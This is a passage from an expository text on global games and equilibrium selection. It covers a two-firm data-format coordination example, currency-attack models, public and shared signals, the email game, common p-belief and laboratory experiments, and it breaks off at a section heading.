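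The limit as ε approaches 0 differs from the game at ε = 0, which has two equilibria for every θ between 1 and 4. For any ε above 0, only one policy survives.

The result also holds for firms with different stakes. Suppose the old format is worth a to firm A and b to firm B, and the noise is tiny. Let q be the probability that B's reading is above B's cutoff when A's reading is at A's cutoff. Then the probability that A's reading is above A's cutoff when B's reading is at B's cutoff is 1 − q, because both probabilities depend only on which firm's error is larger relative to its cutoff. A is indifferent when qθ = a, and B is indifferent when (1 − q)θ = b. Adding these gives θ = a + b, whatever the distribution of the errors. This is again the risk-dominant answer. When stakes differ, Harsanyi and Selten compare the products of what the two players would lose by deviating alone. The product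 is (θ − a)(θ − b) when both switch and ab when both keep the old format, and the first is larger exactly when θ exceeds a + b.

### The gain that both agents give up

The only pair that survives the deletion is close to the over-cautious pair described earlier, which used a cutoff of 2 and got 1 each instead of 1.5 when θ was 1.5. Better tests don't help; they move the cutoff slightly further from 1, from 1.967 at ε = 0.1 towards 2.

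At ε = 0.1, the self-interested agents' worst shortfall is about 1.05 per firm. It occurs when θ is about 1.93, where both keep the old format about 47% of the time and they choose different formats about 43% of the time. In the matching version, two agents with a shared goal and a cutoff of 1 never lose more than about 0.5. If θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the self-interested pair loses about 0.25 on average, which is no better than never switching. The pair gains from the new format only when θ is above that range.

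Self-interest explains the whole difference between a cutoff near 1 and a cutoff near 2. If A keeps the old format on a night when B switches, B loses θ, but A still gets 1 and so has no reason to take B's loss into account. If each agent instead tried to maximize the sum of the two payoffs, the same calculation would give a best common cutoff of 1 − ε/3.

Morris and Shin draw the same conclusion about global games in general. In their investment example, described earlier, players invest only when θ is above about 1/2, although they would gain by investing together whenever θ is above 0.

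Morris and Shin also ask whether talking would help, drawing on work by Baliga and Morris (2000). Suppose the two firms could announce their signals before choosing, and were free to lie. Both could announce truthfully and switch whenever the average of the two signals was above 1. A firm that intends to keep the old format has no reason to mislead its partner, because it gets 1 either way. But if a firm earned even a small bonus whenever its partner switched, it would want to persuade the partner to switch even when it planned to keep the old format itself. Fully truthful announcements would then no longer be an equilibrium, though Morris and Shin note that partly informative talk might still improve on silence.

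### Games without dominance regions

In the matching version, switching is never dominant and keeping is dominant only when θ is negative, so the deletion of dominated strategies cannot start if θ is always positive.

At least three policies then remain equilibria. Both agents can always keep, both can always switch, or both can use a cutoff of 1 − ε/3. The cutoff is the value of x* at which the payoff from switching, x*/2 + ε/6, equals the payoff from keeping, which is now 1/2.

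Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, proves a general theorem for two-player games of this kind in which each player's gain from choosing one of the actions rises with θ and each action is risk-dominant for some values of θ. Without dominance regions, exactly three equilibria remain once the noise is small enough. In these equilibria, players always take one action, always take the other, or switch between them at a single cutoff that tends to the risk-dominant value.

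Noise rules out most patterns of coordination even without dominance regions. Two agents that both saw θ exactly could coordinate on any pattern, such as switching actions when θ is between 3 and 5 and again when it is above 7. With noisy signals, an agent must be indifferent at any signal where it changes its action, and only one signal meets that condition. The dominance regions only ensure that the agents change their action somewhere.

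In the outside-option version without our added region at 4, deletion from below still rules out switching at signals under 1.967. Above 1.967, both the cutoff policy and "always keep" survive deletion.

If we added dominance regions at both ends of the matching version, the deletion would leave only the cutoff of 1 − ε/3. This cutoff also gives a pair with a shared goal its best average payoff when θ is uniform. The two results agree because in that version whatever helps one agent helps the other equally. Private noise would then prevent over-caution and leave only the mismatches near 1.

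### Uncertainty about a shared number

The selection argument also requires the agents to be uncertain about the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate this with a different version of the stag hunt, in which every hunter knows what the stag and a hare are worth, but each has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare too tempting to ignore.

In the data-format game, this would mean that both firms know θ, but each has, say, a 1% chance of finding a private reason to keep the old format. A firm without such a reason should switch if it expects its partner to do the same and 0.99θ is at least 1. Switching is therefore an equilibrium whenever θ is above about 1.01, far below the cutoff of 2. But keeping the old format is still an equilibrium too, so this kind of uncertainty does not select one outcome.

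Independent disturbances have a larger effect in big groups. If 100 firms must all switch, the chance that none of the other 99 has a private reason not to is only 37%, so θ must be at least 2.7. Van Damme and Carlsson think which kind of uncertainty applies depends on the situation. The first kind better fits two firms testing the same new format, and the second better fits two firms with unrelated internal problems.

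### Many agents

Suppose now that many firms belong to a data exchange and that the new format works only if at least a fraction k of them adopt it. A firm that switches gets θ if enough firms switch and nothing otherwise, and a firm that keeps the old format gets 1.

The cutoff depends on what an agent whose signal is exactly at the cutoff expects the others to do. If 100 firms have errors drawn from the same distribution and the prior is flat, a firm can't tell from its reading how its error ranks among the 100, so every rank is equally likely. If all the firms use this reading as their cutoff, the others that switch are those with higher readings, and their number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99.

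Morris and Shin prove the corresponding result for a very large population. With a flat prior, an agent at the cutoff regards every share of joiners between 0 and 1 as equally likely, whatever the shape of the errors, which need not be symmetric or average zero. The chance that at least a fraction k switches is then 1 − k, so in the limit of small noise the agent is indifferent when (1 − k)x* = 1, which gives

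x* = 1/(1 − k)

With uniform errors, the exact cutoff is lower than this by kε.

| Fraction that must switch | Cutoff for small noise |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 4 |
| 9/10 | 10 |

These cutoffs can make firms miss much larger payoffs. If nine tenths of the firms must switch and θ is 9, they all keep the old format and get 1 each, when they could have had 9 each. The formula also assumes that switching alone is worthwhile only at values of θ above the cutoff. If each firm in an exchange wanted the new format for its own use once θ reached 4, a requirement of nine tenths would lead to a cutoff near 4 instead of 10.

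Morris and Shin point out that a much simpler procedure leads to the same choice as the long chain of deletions, which seems to demand a great deal of the agents. An agent estimates θ from its signal, supposes that every share of joiners is equally likely, and takes the best action given both. The supposition is usually wrong, since an agent whose signal is far above the cutoff should expect nearly everyone to switch. The agent still makes the right choice, because a higher θ only strengthens the case for switching. Morris and Shin offer this procedure as a shortcut for economists predicting the outcome and do not claim that it describes how players reason. Van Damme and Carlsson similarly admit that their own proof assumes much more rationality than Rousseau credited to his hunters.

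### Rival predictions for larger groups

With two players, several theories of how players choose among equilibria agree with the global-game result. Van Damme and Carlsson show that this agreement generally does not hold with three or more players. The table applies their formulas to a group in which every firm must switch for the new format to work. It gives the value of θ above which each theory predicts switching.

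| Theory | 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth (1990) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harsanyi and Selten (1988), risk dominance | 2 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Global game | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Güth and Kalkofen (1989) | 2 | 4 | 512 |

The theories differ in how strongly each firm expects the others to act alike. In Güth's theory, each firm acts as if the others will all make the same choice, so the size of the group has no effect. In Güth and Kalkofen's, each firm acts as if every other firm independently has a 1/2 chance of switching, which makes the chance that all nine others switch 1 in 512. Harsanyi and Selten also treat the others' choices as independent, but their probability of switching rises with θ.

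In the global game, the signals are correlated because they all depend on the same θ. A firm at the cutoff therefore assigns probability 1/10 to all nine others switching, much more than if each decided by a coin toss. Private noise selects the risk-dominant outcome for two players, but for larger groups this holds only if we redefine risk dominance as the best reply when every number of others switching is equally likely.

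### Currency attacks

Morris and Shin brought this argument to a wide audience in 1998 with *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. In models of this kind, speculators decide whether to bet against a currency whose exchange rate the central bank has fixed. The bank abandons the fixed rate if enough of them attack, so speculators who expect an attack have a reason to join it.

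Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, uses a version with an explicit solution. The regime has strength θ and falls when the share of attackers exceeds θ. An attacker receives 1 − r if the regime falls and −r if it survives, while an agent who stays out receives 0. If θ is below 0, the regime falls without any attack, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone attacks. If everyone knew θ, both a general attack and no attack would be equilibria for θ between 0 and 1.

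When private errors are small, a speculator whose signal is at the cutoff thinks every share of attackers is equally likely, so the chance that the share exceeds θ is about 1 − θ. The speculator is indifferent when this chance equals the cost r, so the regime falls when θ is below 1 − r. In Lukyanov's model, which has uniform errors and a flat prior, this threshold is exact for errors of any size, and speculators attack if their signals are below (1 + 2ε)(1 − r) − ε.

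If r is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, agents attack at signals below 0.74 and the regime falls when its strength is below 0.7. A regime of strength 0.5 therefore collapses, although it would have survived if everyone had stayed out. One of strength 0.8 survives, although a general attack would have brought it down. Raising r, the cost of attacking, from 0.3 to 0.4 saves every regime with a strength between 0.6 and 0.7. A model with two equilibria could not be used to predict this effect, because it does not determine which equilibrium occurs before or after the change.

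The prediction assumes that the cost is fixed in advance. If the policymaker knows θ and raises the cost only when the regime is worth defending, speculators can infer from the increase that θ is not very low. This inference removes the lower dominance region, and Lukyanov finds a range of equilibria.

### More actions and other kinds of noise

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the theory to games with any number of players and actions, in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others (strategic complementarities). They prove that as the noise vanishes, only one combination of policies survives the deletion. Which one survives may depend on the shape of the noise, even when the noise is extremely small, but they give conditions on the payoffs under which the shape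 does not matter.

This dependence can arise with just three firms that have two actions each. Suppose A needs C to be able to read its files, C needs the same of B, and B needs the same of A. Each firm gets θ from switching if the firm it depends on also switches. If all three firms' errors come from the same bell curve, each firm at the cutoff thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the firm it depends on read a higher number, and the cutoff is 2.

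Now give the firms different tests, with errors that come in tiny units and three equally likely values each.

| Firm | Possible errors, in tiny units |
|---|---|
| A | −3, −1, +4 |
| B | −4, +1, +3 |
| C | −2, 0, +2 |

All three tests are right on average, but C's error is larger than A's, B's is larger than C's, and A's is larger than B's, each with probability 5/9. At a common cutoff, every firm therefore thinks there is a 5/9 chance that the firm it depends on will switch, and the cutoff falls to 9/5, or 1.8. If A and B exchange their tests, each probability becomes 4/9 and the cutoff rises to 2.25. Making the units smaller changes neither cutoff. Two firms that depend on each other can't produce this effect, because their two probabilities always add up to 1. The effect also doesn't occur in the data exchange when all the firms' errors come from the same distribution.

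The flat prior matters less. Morris and Shin prove that when the noise is small, any smooth prior that puts some weight on every value of θ leads to nearly the same cutoff as a flat one, because a smooth prior is nearly flat over an interval as short as the range of the errors. The result no longer holds when the signals are imprecise compared with what the agents already know in common, and there can then be several equilibria again.

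Vasconcelos and Touri (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations*, study agents whose signals are counts, such as the number of molecules a bacterium detects or photons an optical sensor detects. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of random events in a fixed period, with an average proportional to θ. An estimate of θ based on such a count has a typical error proportional to √θ, so the error is twice as large at θ = 4 as at θ = 1. Vasconcelos and Touri use a Gamma prior, which covers only positive values, instead of a flat one.

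Vasconcelos and Touri study a game in which agents choose whether to activate, at a cost that depends on θ and with a benefit that grows with the number of others that activate. They give a condition under which this game has an equilibrium in cutoff policies. Calculating the cutoff for a large but finite group is hard, so they let the number of agents go to infinity and look for the maximum of a potential function, which rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff by changing its choice. In their numerical examples this function has only one peak, which suggests a single cutoff, but they have not proved that it always has only one.

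## Information that brings several outcomes back

The single cutoff near 2 depends on what agents know about each other's information. The derivation assumes that each agent has only its own signal, that the errors are independent, and that nothing before the choice reveals one agent's signal to another. If any of these assumptions fails, several equilibria can return even though the payoffs are the same.

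### Public signals

A public signal is a reading of θ that all agents see and know that all see, such as a published test report. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, start from the regime-change game, in which a regime of strength θ falls if the share of attackers exceeds θ, and attacking costs r. Each agent gets a private signal whose error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σx, and everyone sees a public signal z whose error has standard deviation σz. The prior is flat. Angeletos and Werning credit Morris and Shin with the result that there is one equilibrium for every value of z if and only if

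σx ≤ √(2π) × σz²

√(2π) is about 2.507. If σx is 0.1, then σz² must be at least 0.0399 to guarantee a single equilibrium, so σz must be at least about 0.2. If the public signal is more accurate than that, there are several equilibria for some values of z.

The condition follows from two requirements.

1. If agents attack at private signals below x*, fewer of them attack when θ is higher. The regime falls below the strength θ* at which the share of attackers is exactly θ*. This gives x* = θ* + σx Φ⁻¹(θ*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.
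2. An agent that reads x* must be indifferent, so it must believe with probability r that θ is below θ*. Its belief combines x* and z, with more weight on the more accurate signal.
3. Putting the two together gives Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (σx/σz²)θ* = K, where K depends on z and r but not on θ*.
4. The first term rises with a slope of at least √(2π), and the second pulls the left side down with a slope of σx/σz². If σx/σz² is no more than √(2π), the left side never falls, so there is one solution. Otherwise it falls in the middle, and some values of z give three solutions.

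The table shows the solutions when σx is 0.1, r is 0.5 and the public signal happens to be 0.5.

| Public standard deviation | Strength below which the regime falls |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.016, 0.5 or 0.984 |
| 0.1 | almost 0, 0.5 or almost 1 |

In the last row, agents attack at private readings below 1.5 in one equilibrium and only below −0.5 in another. The high cutoff of 1.5 sustains itself through what agents expect of each other. An agent that reads 1.5 when the public signal is 0.5 gives both signals equal weight and estimates θ at about 1. The other agents' readings scatter around θ, so it expects nearly all of them to read less than 1.5 and attack. The attack then succeeds if θ is below 1, which has a probability of one half, just enough to justify the cost of 0.5. With private signals alone, an agent at the cutoff would consider every share of attackers equally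 likely, and that belief would allow only one cutoff.

The public signal therefore matters mainly because it helps agents predict each other. When private signals are much more accurate than the public one, an agent moves its estimate of θ from its private signal towards z by about σx²/σz² of the distance between them. How much the agent learns about the others depends on the size of this move relative to σx, the spread of their readings. Dividing by σx gives the σx/σz² in the condition. If private signals become ten times as accurate, the public signal can become only about three times as accurate before several equilibria appear. When σx is 0.01, they appear once σz falls below 0.063.

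If private errors shrink to zero while the public signal's precision stays fixed, agents stop using the public signal. The regime then falls whenever the fundamental is below 1 − r, as it does without a public signal.

### Prices and reports of what others do

Angeletos and Werning doubt that public information usually stays fixed while private information improves. In their main model, agents trade an asset that pays θ before they decide whether to attack. Traders with better signals bet more heavily on them, so the price follows θ more closely, although random changes in supply keep it from revealing θ exactly. The price is a public signal whose error is proportional to σx².

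Suppose that the error in private signals, σx, is 0.2 and the price has an error of 0.4. There is one equilibrium, since several would require a public error below 0.28. If σx is halved to 0.1, the price error falls to a quarter of its former size, 0.1. The limit falls only to 0.2, so several equilibria appear. Better private signals had the opposite effect when the error in the public signal was fixed.

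The price itself can become unpredictable if the asset pays more when fewer agents attack. A high price then discourages attacks, which raises the asset's payoff and justifies the high price. A low price can be self-fulfilling in the same way.

Several equilibria can also exist without a market. In another version, this happens when the errors are small and everyone sees a noisy public measure of how many agents are attacking. Taken literally, this version has agents reacting to choices that others are making at the same moment. Angeletos and Werning report similar results for a model in which some agents move early and the rest see a noisy signal of those early moves.

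These results depend on the error in the public signal shrinking fast enough as private signals improve. If the asset's payoff is only loosely related to θ, the price contains an error that better private signals can't remove, and sufficiently accurate private signals again lead to a single equilibrium. So markets don't always bring several outcomes back.

### Visible policy choices

*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) adds a policymaker who knows θ and can take a costly measure that raises the cost of attacking. If the regime survives, the policymaker gets θ minus the share of agents who attack, minus the cost of the measure. Agents see the measure before they choose whether to attack, so they can learn about θ from it.

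The formulas in Lukyanov's version let us compare three equilibria of one game, in which attacking normally costs 0.3 and private errors are uniform with ε = 0.1.

- Agents ignore the measure, so the policymaker never pays for it. The regime falls if its strength is below 0.7.
- Agents hold back once they see a measure that costs the policymaker 0.2. The policymaker takes it if θ is between 0.2 and 0.34, and the regime falls only if θ is below 0.2.
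- Agents hold back only for a measure that costs 0.5. The policymaker takes it if θ is between 0.5 and 0.56, and the regime falls if θ is below 0.5.

A regime of strength 0.4 survives only in the second case. Agents can reasonably hold back there because only a policymaker with θ of at least 0.2 would accept a loss of 0.2 to save the regime, and such a regime survives if nobody attacks. A policymaker with θ above 0.34 doesn't need the measure. Agents who see no measure therefore know that θ is either very low or fairly high, and they attack only if their reading is below 0.28.

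The agents' expectations determine both what the policymaker does and whether it works. Angeletos and colleagues show that several equilibria can remain even if each agent observes the policy with a private error. Lukyanov adds that when private signals are accurate, the policymaker never gains from an equilibrium that requires a stronger measure.

Public information can also remove unwanted equilibria if somebody controls its timing. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, study agents who can revise their choices at random moments. A designer who wants them to take one action stays silent while they take it. If too many abandon it, the designer releases a public signal that will probably make them slightly more confident but has a small chance of making them more pessimistic. Repeated signals of this kind move beliefs towards the point where the preferred action is dominant.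 If the action is dominant in at least one possible state, agents who foresee this have no reason to abandon it, so the only equilibrium is the one the designer wants. The method requires a designer who observes the agents' choices and can respond to them, which two firms acting on one night do not have.

### Signals shared within groups

Many sources of information are shared by several agents but not all of them. For example, some firms in a data exchange might buy the same consultant's report. *Coordination with Local Information* (Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game in which the safe action pays 0 and the risky action pays the share of other agents that take it, minus a cost θ. Agents take the risky action if their signal of this cost is below a cutoff.

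When three agents each see a separate signal, the only equilibrium cutoff is 1/2. If all three see the same signal, any cutoff from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium, regardless of the signal's accuracy. If two share a signal and the third has its own, the equilibrium cutoffs range from 1/3 to 2/3 as the noise vanishes.

For n agents that see one signal each, let S be the sum of the squared fractions of agents that see each signal. As the noise vanishes, the lowest cutoff is

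n(1 − S) / (2(n − 1))

and the highest is 1 minus this. The table applies the formula to 100 agents.

| Who shares a signal | Possible cutoffs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 |
| One pair | 0.4999 to 0.5001 |
| Ten groups of ten | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Two groups of fifty | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Everybody | 0 to 1 |

If just two agents rely on the same source, the equilibrium is no longer unique, but the effect is negligible. The single-cutoff prediction remains a good approximation unless a substantial fraction of the agents share one source.

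Dahleh and colleagues prove that when agents see more than one signal, several equilibria exist if the signals in some group are nested and nobody outside the group sees any of them. Signals are nested when each member sees everything the previous member sees and perhaps more. Suppose agent 1 sees one signal and agent 2 sees that signal and another. Agent 2 can predict exactly what agent 1 will do and should do the same unless its own information is extreme, so the signal they share lets them coordinate.

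Adding an agent 3 that sees only agent 2's extra signal brings back a single equilibrium. Agent 2 can predict both of the others, but that isn't enough to produce several equilibria, because agents 1 and 3 can't predict each other. If a fourth agent sees the same signal as agent 3, those two can predict each other, and several equilibria return.

### Errors that copies have in common

Two copies of one AI model that receive the same test results may also misread them in the same way. In the data-format game, suppose both agents read x = θ + u, where the shared error u is uniform between −ε and +ε.

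Two agents with the same reading and an agreed cutoff of 1 never mismatch, but they can both choose the worse format. When θ is 1 + d, with d between 0 and ε, both keep the old format with probability (ε − d)/(2ε), and each loses d. The expected shortfall is the product of the two, which is largest at d = ε/2, where it equals ε/8. The same holds when θ is below 1. With ε = 0.1, the worst shortfall is 0.0125, compared with about 0.5 for independent errors in the matching version. Taylor's lower bound of 0.5 does not apply, because the agents' choices are no longer independent once θ is fixed. The common error u acts as shared randomness, since adding it to both readings has the same effect as subtracting it from both cutoffs.

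In the outside-option version, if two self-interested agents both know that their errors are identical, each knows what the other has read, so x is common knowledge.

1. With a flat prior, both agents expect θ to be x.
2. If its partner switches, an agent expects x from switching and 1 from keeping. Both switching is therefore an equilibrium whenever x is at least 1.
3. If its partner keeps, an agent should switch only if x is above about 3.95, as we found earlier for ε = 0.1. Both keeping is therefore an equilibrium at any lower x.
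4. Between 1 and 3.95 both outcomes are equilibria, so any shared cutoff in that range is an equilibrium policy.

Deletion of dominated actions stops after its first round, because an agent that reads 1.05 now knows that its partner also read 1.05.

This widens the range of outcomes in both directions. Self-interested copies could use a cutoff of 1, which is far better for both of them than the cutoff near 2 that results from private noise. They could also use a cutoff of 3.9, and both would then forgo a gain of almost 2.9 when θ is just below that cutoff. The payoffs and signals don't determine which cutoff they will use, so their training, instructions or an earlier agreement would have to.

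Copies may differ slightly, perhaps because each run involves some randomness. Suppose each reading also contains a small private error of at most δ. The common error cancels when an agent compares its reading with its partner's, so the earlier calculation applies with δ in place of ε. In theory, there is again a single cutoff, 2 − δ/3, however small δ is. But each round of deletion moves a bound by less than 2δ. If δ is 0.0001, getting from 1 to near 2 takes about 5,000 rounds or more, so it is doubtful that such a small difference would determine what real agents do.

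The benefit for agents with a shared goal doesn't disappear so abruptly. With a common error of up to ε = 0.1 and a private error of up to δ = 0.001, agents who use a cutoff of 1 fail to match at most δ/(3ε) of the time, or about 0.3%.

### The email game

Players with private information might naturally send each other messages. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) considered players who face one of two coordination games, where only one player learns which. He showed that even a large number of confirmations may not help if each one can fail to arrive.

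We can build such a game from the outside-option payoffs. The new format is worth 0.5 with probability 0.51 or 1.5 with probability 0.49. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses the same two probabilities. Firm A learns the value. If it is 1.5, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer sent and chooses a format.

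1. If A's computer sent nothing, A knows that the new format is worth 0.5 and keeps the old one.
2. If B's computer received nothing, either the value is 0.5 or A's message failed. The first is about 99% likely, and A then keeps the old format, so B keeps it too.
3. If A's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message or B's confirmation failed. The message would have failed first, so this is slightly more likely, at 1/1.99 or 50.3%. In that case B keeps the old format. Switching therefore pays A at most 0.497 × 1.5, or about 0.75, and A keeps.
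4. If B's computer sent one confirmation and got no reply, there is a 50.3% chance that the confirmation failed. By step 3, A then keeps the old format. Switching again pays at most 0.75, and B keeps.

The same calculation applies to two messages, three messages and any larger number, so neither agent ever switches. When the new format is better, the computers send 100 messages on average. After that many messages, both agents know that the value is 1.5, both know that both know, and so on for many levels. But whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and that uncertainty is enough to undermine each earlier level in turn.

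The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If the good format were worth 2.5, switching in step 3 could yield up to 1.24, and the argument would fail. The threshold is about 2, above which switching is risk-dominant. In the matching version, agents can also succeed when the good format is worth 1.5. A can switch whenever the format is good and B whenever a message arrives, and they mismatch on only 1% of the nights when it is good. This is an equilibrium because an agent that hears nothing back still has a nearly 50% chance that the other has switched, which makes switching better than keeping.

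*Faulty Communication*, which examines variations on Rubinstein's game, finds that the result survives more realistic timing of messages and more than two players. But the result no longer holds in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), which introduces a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. In our example, suppose the mediator sends each firm one message when the new format is good, and each message has a 1% chance of failing. A firm that receives its message is 99% sure that its partner did too, so switching has an expected payoff of 1.485 if the partner switches on receipt. The firms can therefore coordinate with one message each, whereas a hundred confirmations between them were not enough. This works as long as messages fail no more than a third of the time.

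### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, replaced knowledge with belief held with probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief if all agents believe it with probability at least p, all believe with probability at least p that all do so, and so on without end. When p is close to 1, common p-belief can support nearly the same behavior as common knowledge.

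The definition explains why the mediator succeeds. At a value of 1.5, an agent switches only if it is at least 2/3 sure that its partner will switch. When both messages arrive, each agent is 99% sure that both did, 99% sure that the other is 99% sure, and so on, so the good news is common 0.99-belief. In Rubinstein's arrangement, however long the exchange, one of the agents thinks it slightly more likely than not that its last message failed, so the good news is never common 2/3-belief.

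Private signals with a flat prior fail for the same reason. An agent whose reading is just above a cutoff k thinks there is about a 50% chance that its partner's reading is also above k. So whatever the cutoff, the event that both readings are above it is never common p-belief for p above 1/2. An agent that switches only above some cutoff must therefore be willing to switch when it is about 50% sure that its partner will too, which is reasonable only if the format is worth about 2. An accurate public signal helps because agents that see it can be much more than 50% sure of what the others will do.

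### Other small perturbations

Private noise is only one way to disturb the agents' information slightly. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that the choice of disturbance determines which action is selected. An action is rationalizable if an agent could choose it when all the agents are rational and this is common knowledge. If the set of possible payoffs and beliefs is rich enough, then for any rationalizable action, some small change in the agent's beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one.

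An email game can illustrate this by selecting the opposite outcome from the one above. Suppose the new format is equally likely to be worth 5 or 1.5, and at 5 it is worth having even if only one player has it. A's computer now sends a message only if the value is 1.5, and each message has a 4/7 chance of failing.

- If the value is 5, A switches whatever B does.
- If B receives nothing, there is a 64% chance that the value is 5, so B switches.
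- If A has sent one message and received no reply, there is a 70% chance that the message failed and B switches. Switching pays at least 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05, so A switches.
- The same figures apply after any number of messages, so both agents always switch.

In both email games, agents that have exchanged many messages know that the value is 1.5, know that they know it, and so on for many levels. They keep the old format in one game and switch in the other because their beliefs differ at levels too high for any realistic inquiry to reveal.

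Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that if we allow for small mistakes about beliefs of this kind, the only robust predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. At a value of 1.5, both actions are rationalizable, so we can't robustly predict which one agents will choose. The rule that agents choose the risk-dominant action is therefore not robust in their sense.

Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, replies that this test is stricter than necessary in many settings. The richness condition essentially drops all common-knowledge assumptions about payoffs, but real agents may have some common knowledge about them.

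Private noise can also be defended as realistic, and not just as a way to get a unique prediction. Two firms that test the same format separately will make separate errors. If their tests are similar and they know little beforehand, each can reasonably hold the 50% belief that the cutoff of 2 depends on. The second email game needs a probability of 70% at every step, which comes from a message system that fails more often than it works. The first ten messages would all get through only about once in 4,800 attempts, so agents would almost never reach the deep levels of knowledge that make the example striking.

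This defense seems strong for firms that run their own tests, and it gives a reason to expect a cutoff near 2 instead of treating every outcome as equally plausible. It is much weaker for firms that rely on one published benchmark, or for copies of a model that read the same file. In those cases, private noise is a less natural assumption, and the payoffs alone don't determine the cutoff.

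## Laboratory experiments with people

Most laboratory tests use the outside-option version, which students play at computers without talking. With two players and accurate private signals, the predicted cutoff is about twice the safe payoff, while the best cutoff for the pair is close to the safe payoff. Between these two points, the higher people's cutoffs are, the more of the possible gain they give up.

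### Cutoffs in groups of fifteen

*Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) tested the currency-attack game on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. The screens showed only two options, A and B, so that nobody would think about speculation. The students played in groups of 15. For each decision, the computer drew θ between 10 and 90, with every value equally likely. The safe option paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid θ if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise, and the number required fell as θ rose. When θ was 40, the required number was 10 in most sessions and 6 in the rest.

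Each person made 160 decisions, ten per round. In 12 of the 25 sessions, participants saw private signals of θ with uniformly distributed errors of up to 10 points, and in the other 13 they all saw θ itself. After each round they learned the true θ and how many people had taken the risk in each of the ten situations.

The ten numbers appeared in random order, so the display did not push people towards cutoffs. Even so, in the first round about 11 of the 15 people in an average session made choices that fitted a cutoff and avoided dominated actions, and in the last four rounds at least 13 did. This is only weak evidence for the theory. Heinemann and colleagues note that a cutoff is the best reply both to people who use cutoffs and to people who choose at random, so even someone who has never thought about iterated deletion should use one. The position of the cutoff is a better test. The table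 gives average cutoffs for people who had not played before.

| Safe payoff | People needed at θ = 40 | Payoff-dominant cutoff | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, θ shown to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 6 | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With private signals and a safe payoff of 20, people's cutoffs were close to the predicted ones. With a safe payoff of 50, people took more risk than predicted, and their cutoffs were a little less than halfway from the payoff-dominant value to the predicted one. Still, with private signals, every change in the payoffs moved the average cutoff in the predicted direction.

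The order of the two halves also mattered, which the theory does not predict. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50 began to succeed at values of θ about 5 points lower than groups that started with 20. Many people wrote afterwards that they took the risk whenever the number exceeded the safe payoff by some margin, such as 10 or 20, and adjusted the margin as they went. With a safe payoff of 50, the risky option needs fewer people to succeed at the values of θ where it becomes worthwhile, so a small margin is enough. Groups seem to have kept this small margin in the harder task, where the safe payoff was 20.

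The size of the group probably matters too. When everyone saw θ, no group settled on an outcome that needed more than 12 of its 15 members. Heinemann and colleagues compare this with a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which the better outcomes required every member to cooperate. Groups of 14 to 16 never did better than the most cautious outcome, while pairs coordinated. Results from pairs may therefore not apply to large groups.

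### When everyone sees θ

If all 15 people see θ, the game has many equilibria. For example, with a safe payoff of 20 and the more demanding requirement, any common cutoff from 20 to 76 is an equilibrium. One might therefore expect groups that see θ to differ from each other much more than groups with private signals do.

In nine inexperienced groups that saw θ under these conditions, the threshold at which the risky option began to succeed ranged from about 33 to 48. In ten groups with private signals, it ranged from about 38 to 50. Public information lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points on average across the whole experiment. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), concludes that the two conditions were about equally predictable and that public information moves cutoffs towards the payoff-dominant value.

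Public information made behavior within a group more orderly. In 24 of 26 half-sessions with public information, a single cutoff value of θ separated the cases where the risky option failed from those where it succeeded. With private signals, this was true in only 9 of 24 half-sessions.

Heinemann and colleagues also counted the decisions that people would have wanted to change once they knew the result. With private signals, this was about one decision in ten, and the rate stopped falling after three rounds. In simulations where everyone used the same equilibrium cutoff, the rate was still 6% to 7%. So most of these regrets came from errors in the signals, which also caused the mismatches near a cutoff in the two-player game. With public information, regrets kept falling as people gained experience.

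Groups that saw θ behaved much as if each person expected every other person to take the risk with probability 2/3, independently of the rest. Under that assumption, the best replies in the sessions with the more demanding requirement are cutoffs of 40 and 52 for the two safe payoffs. In those sessions, the risky option began to succeed at 40.5 and 52.8 on average. But Heinemann and colleagues chose 2/3 after seeing the data, so this match is not an independent test.

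### Learning to be cautious

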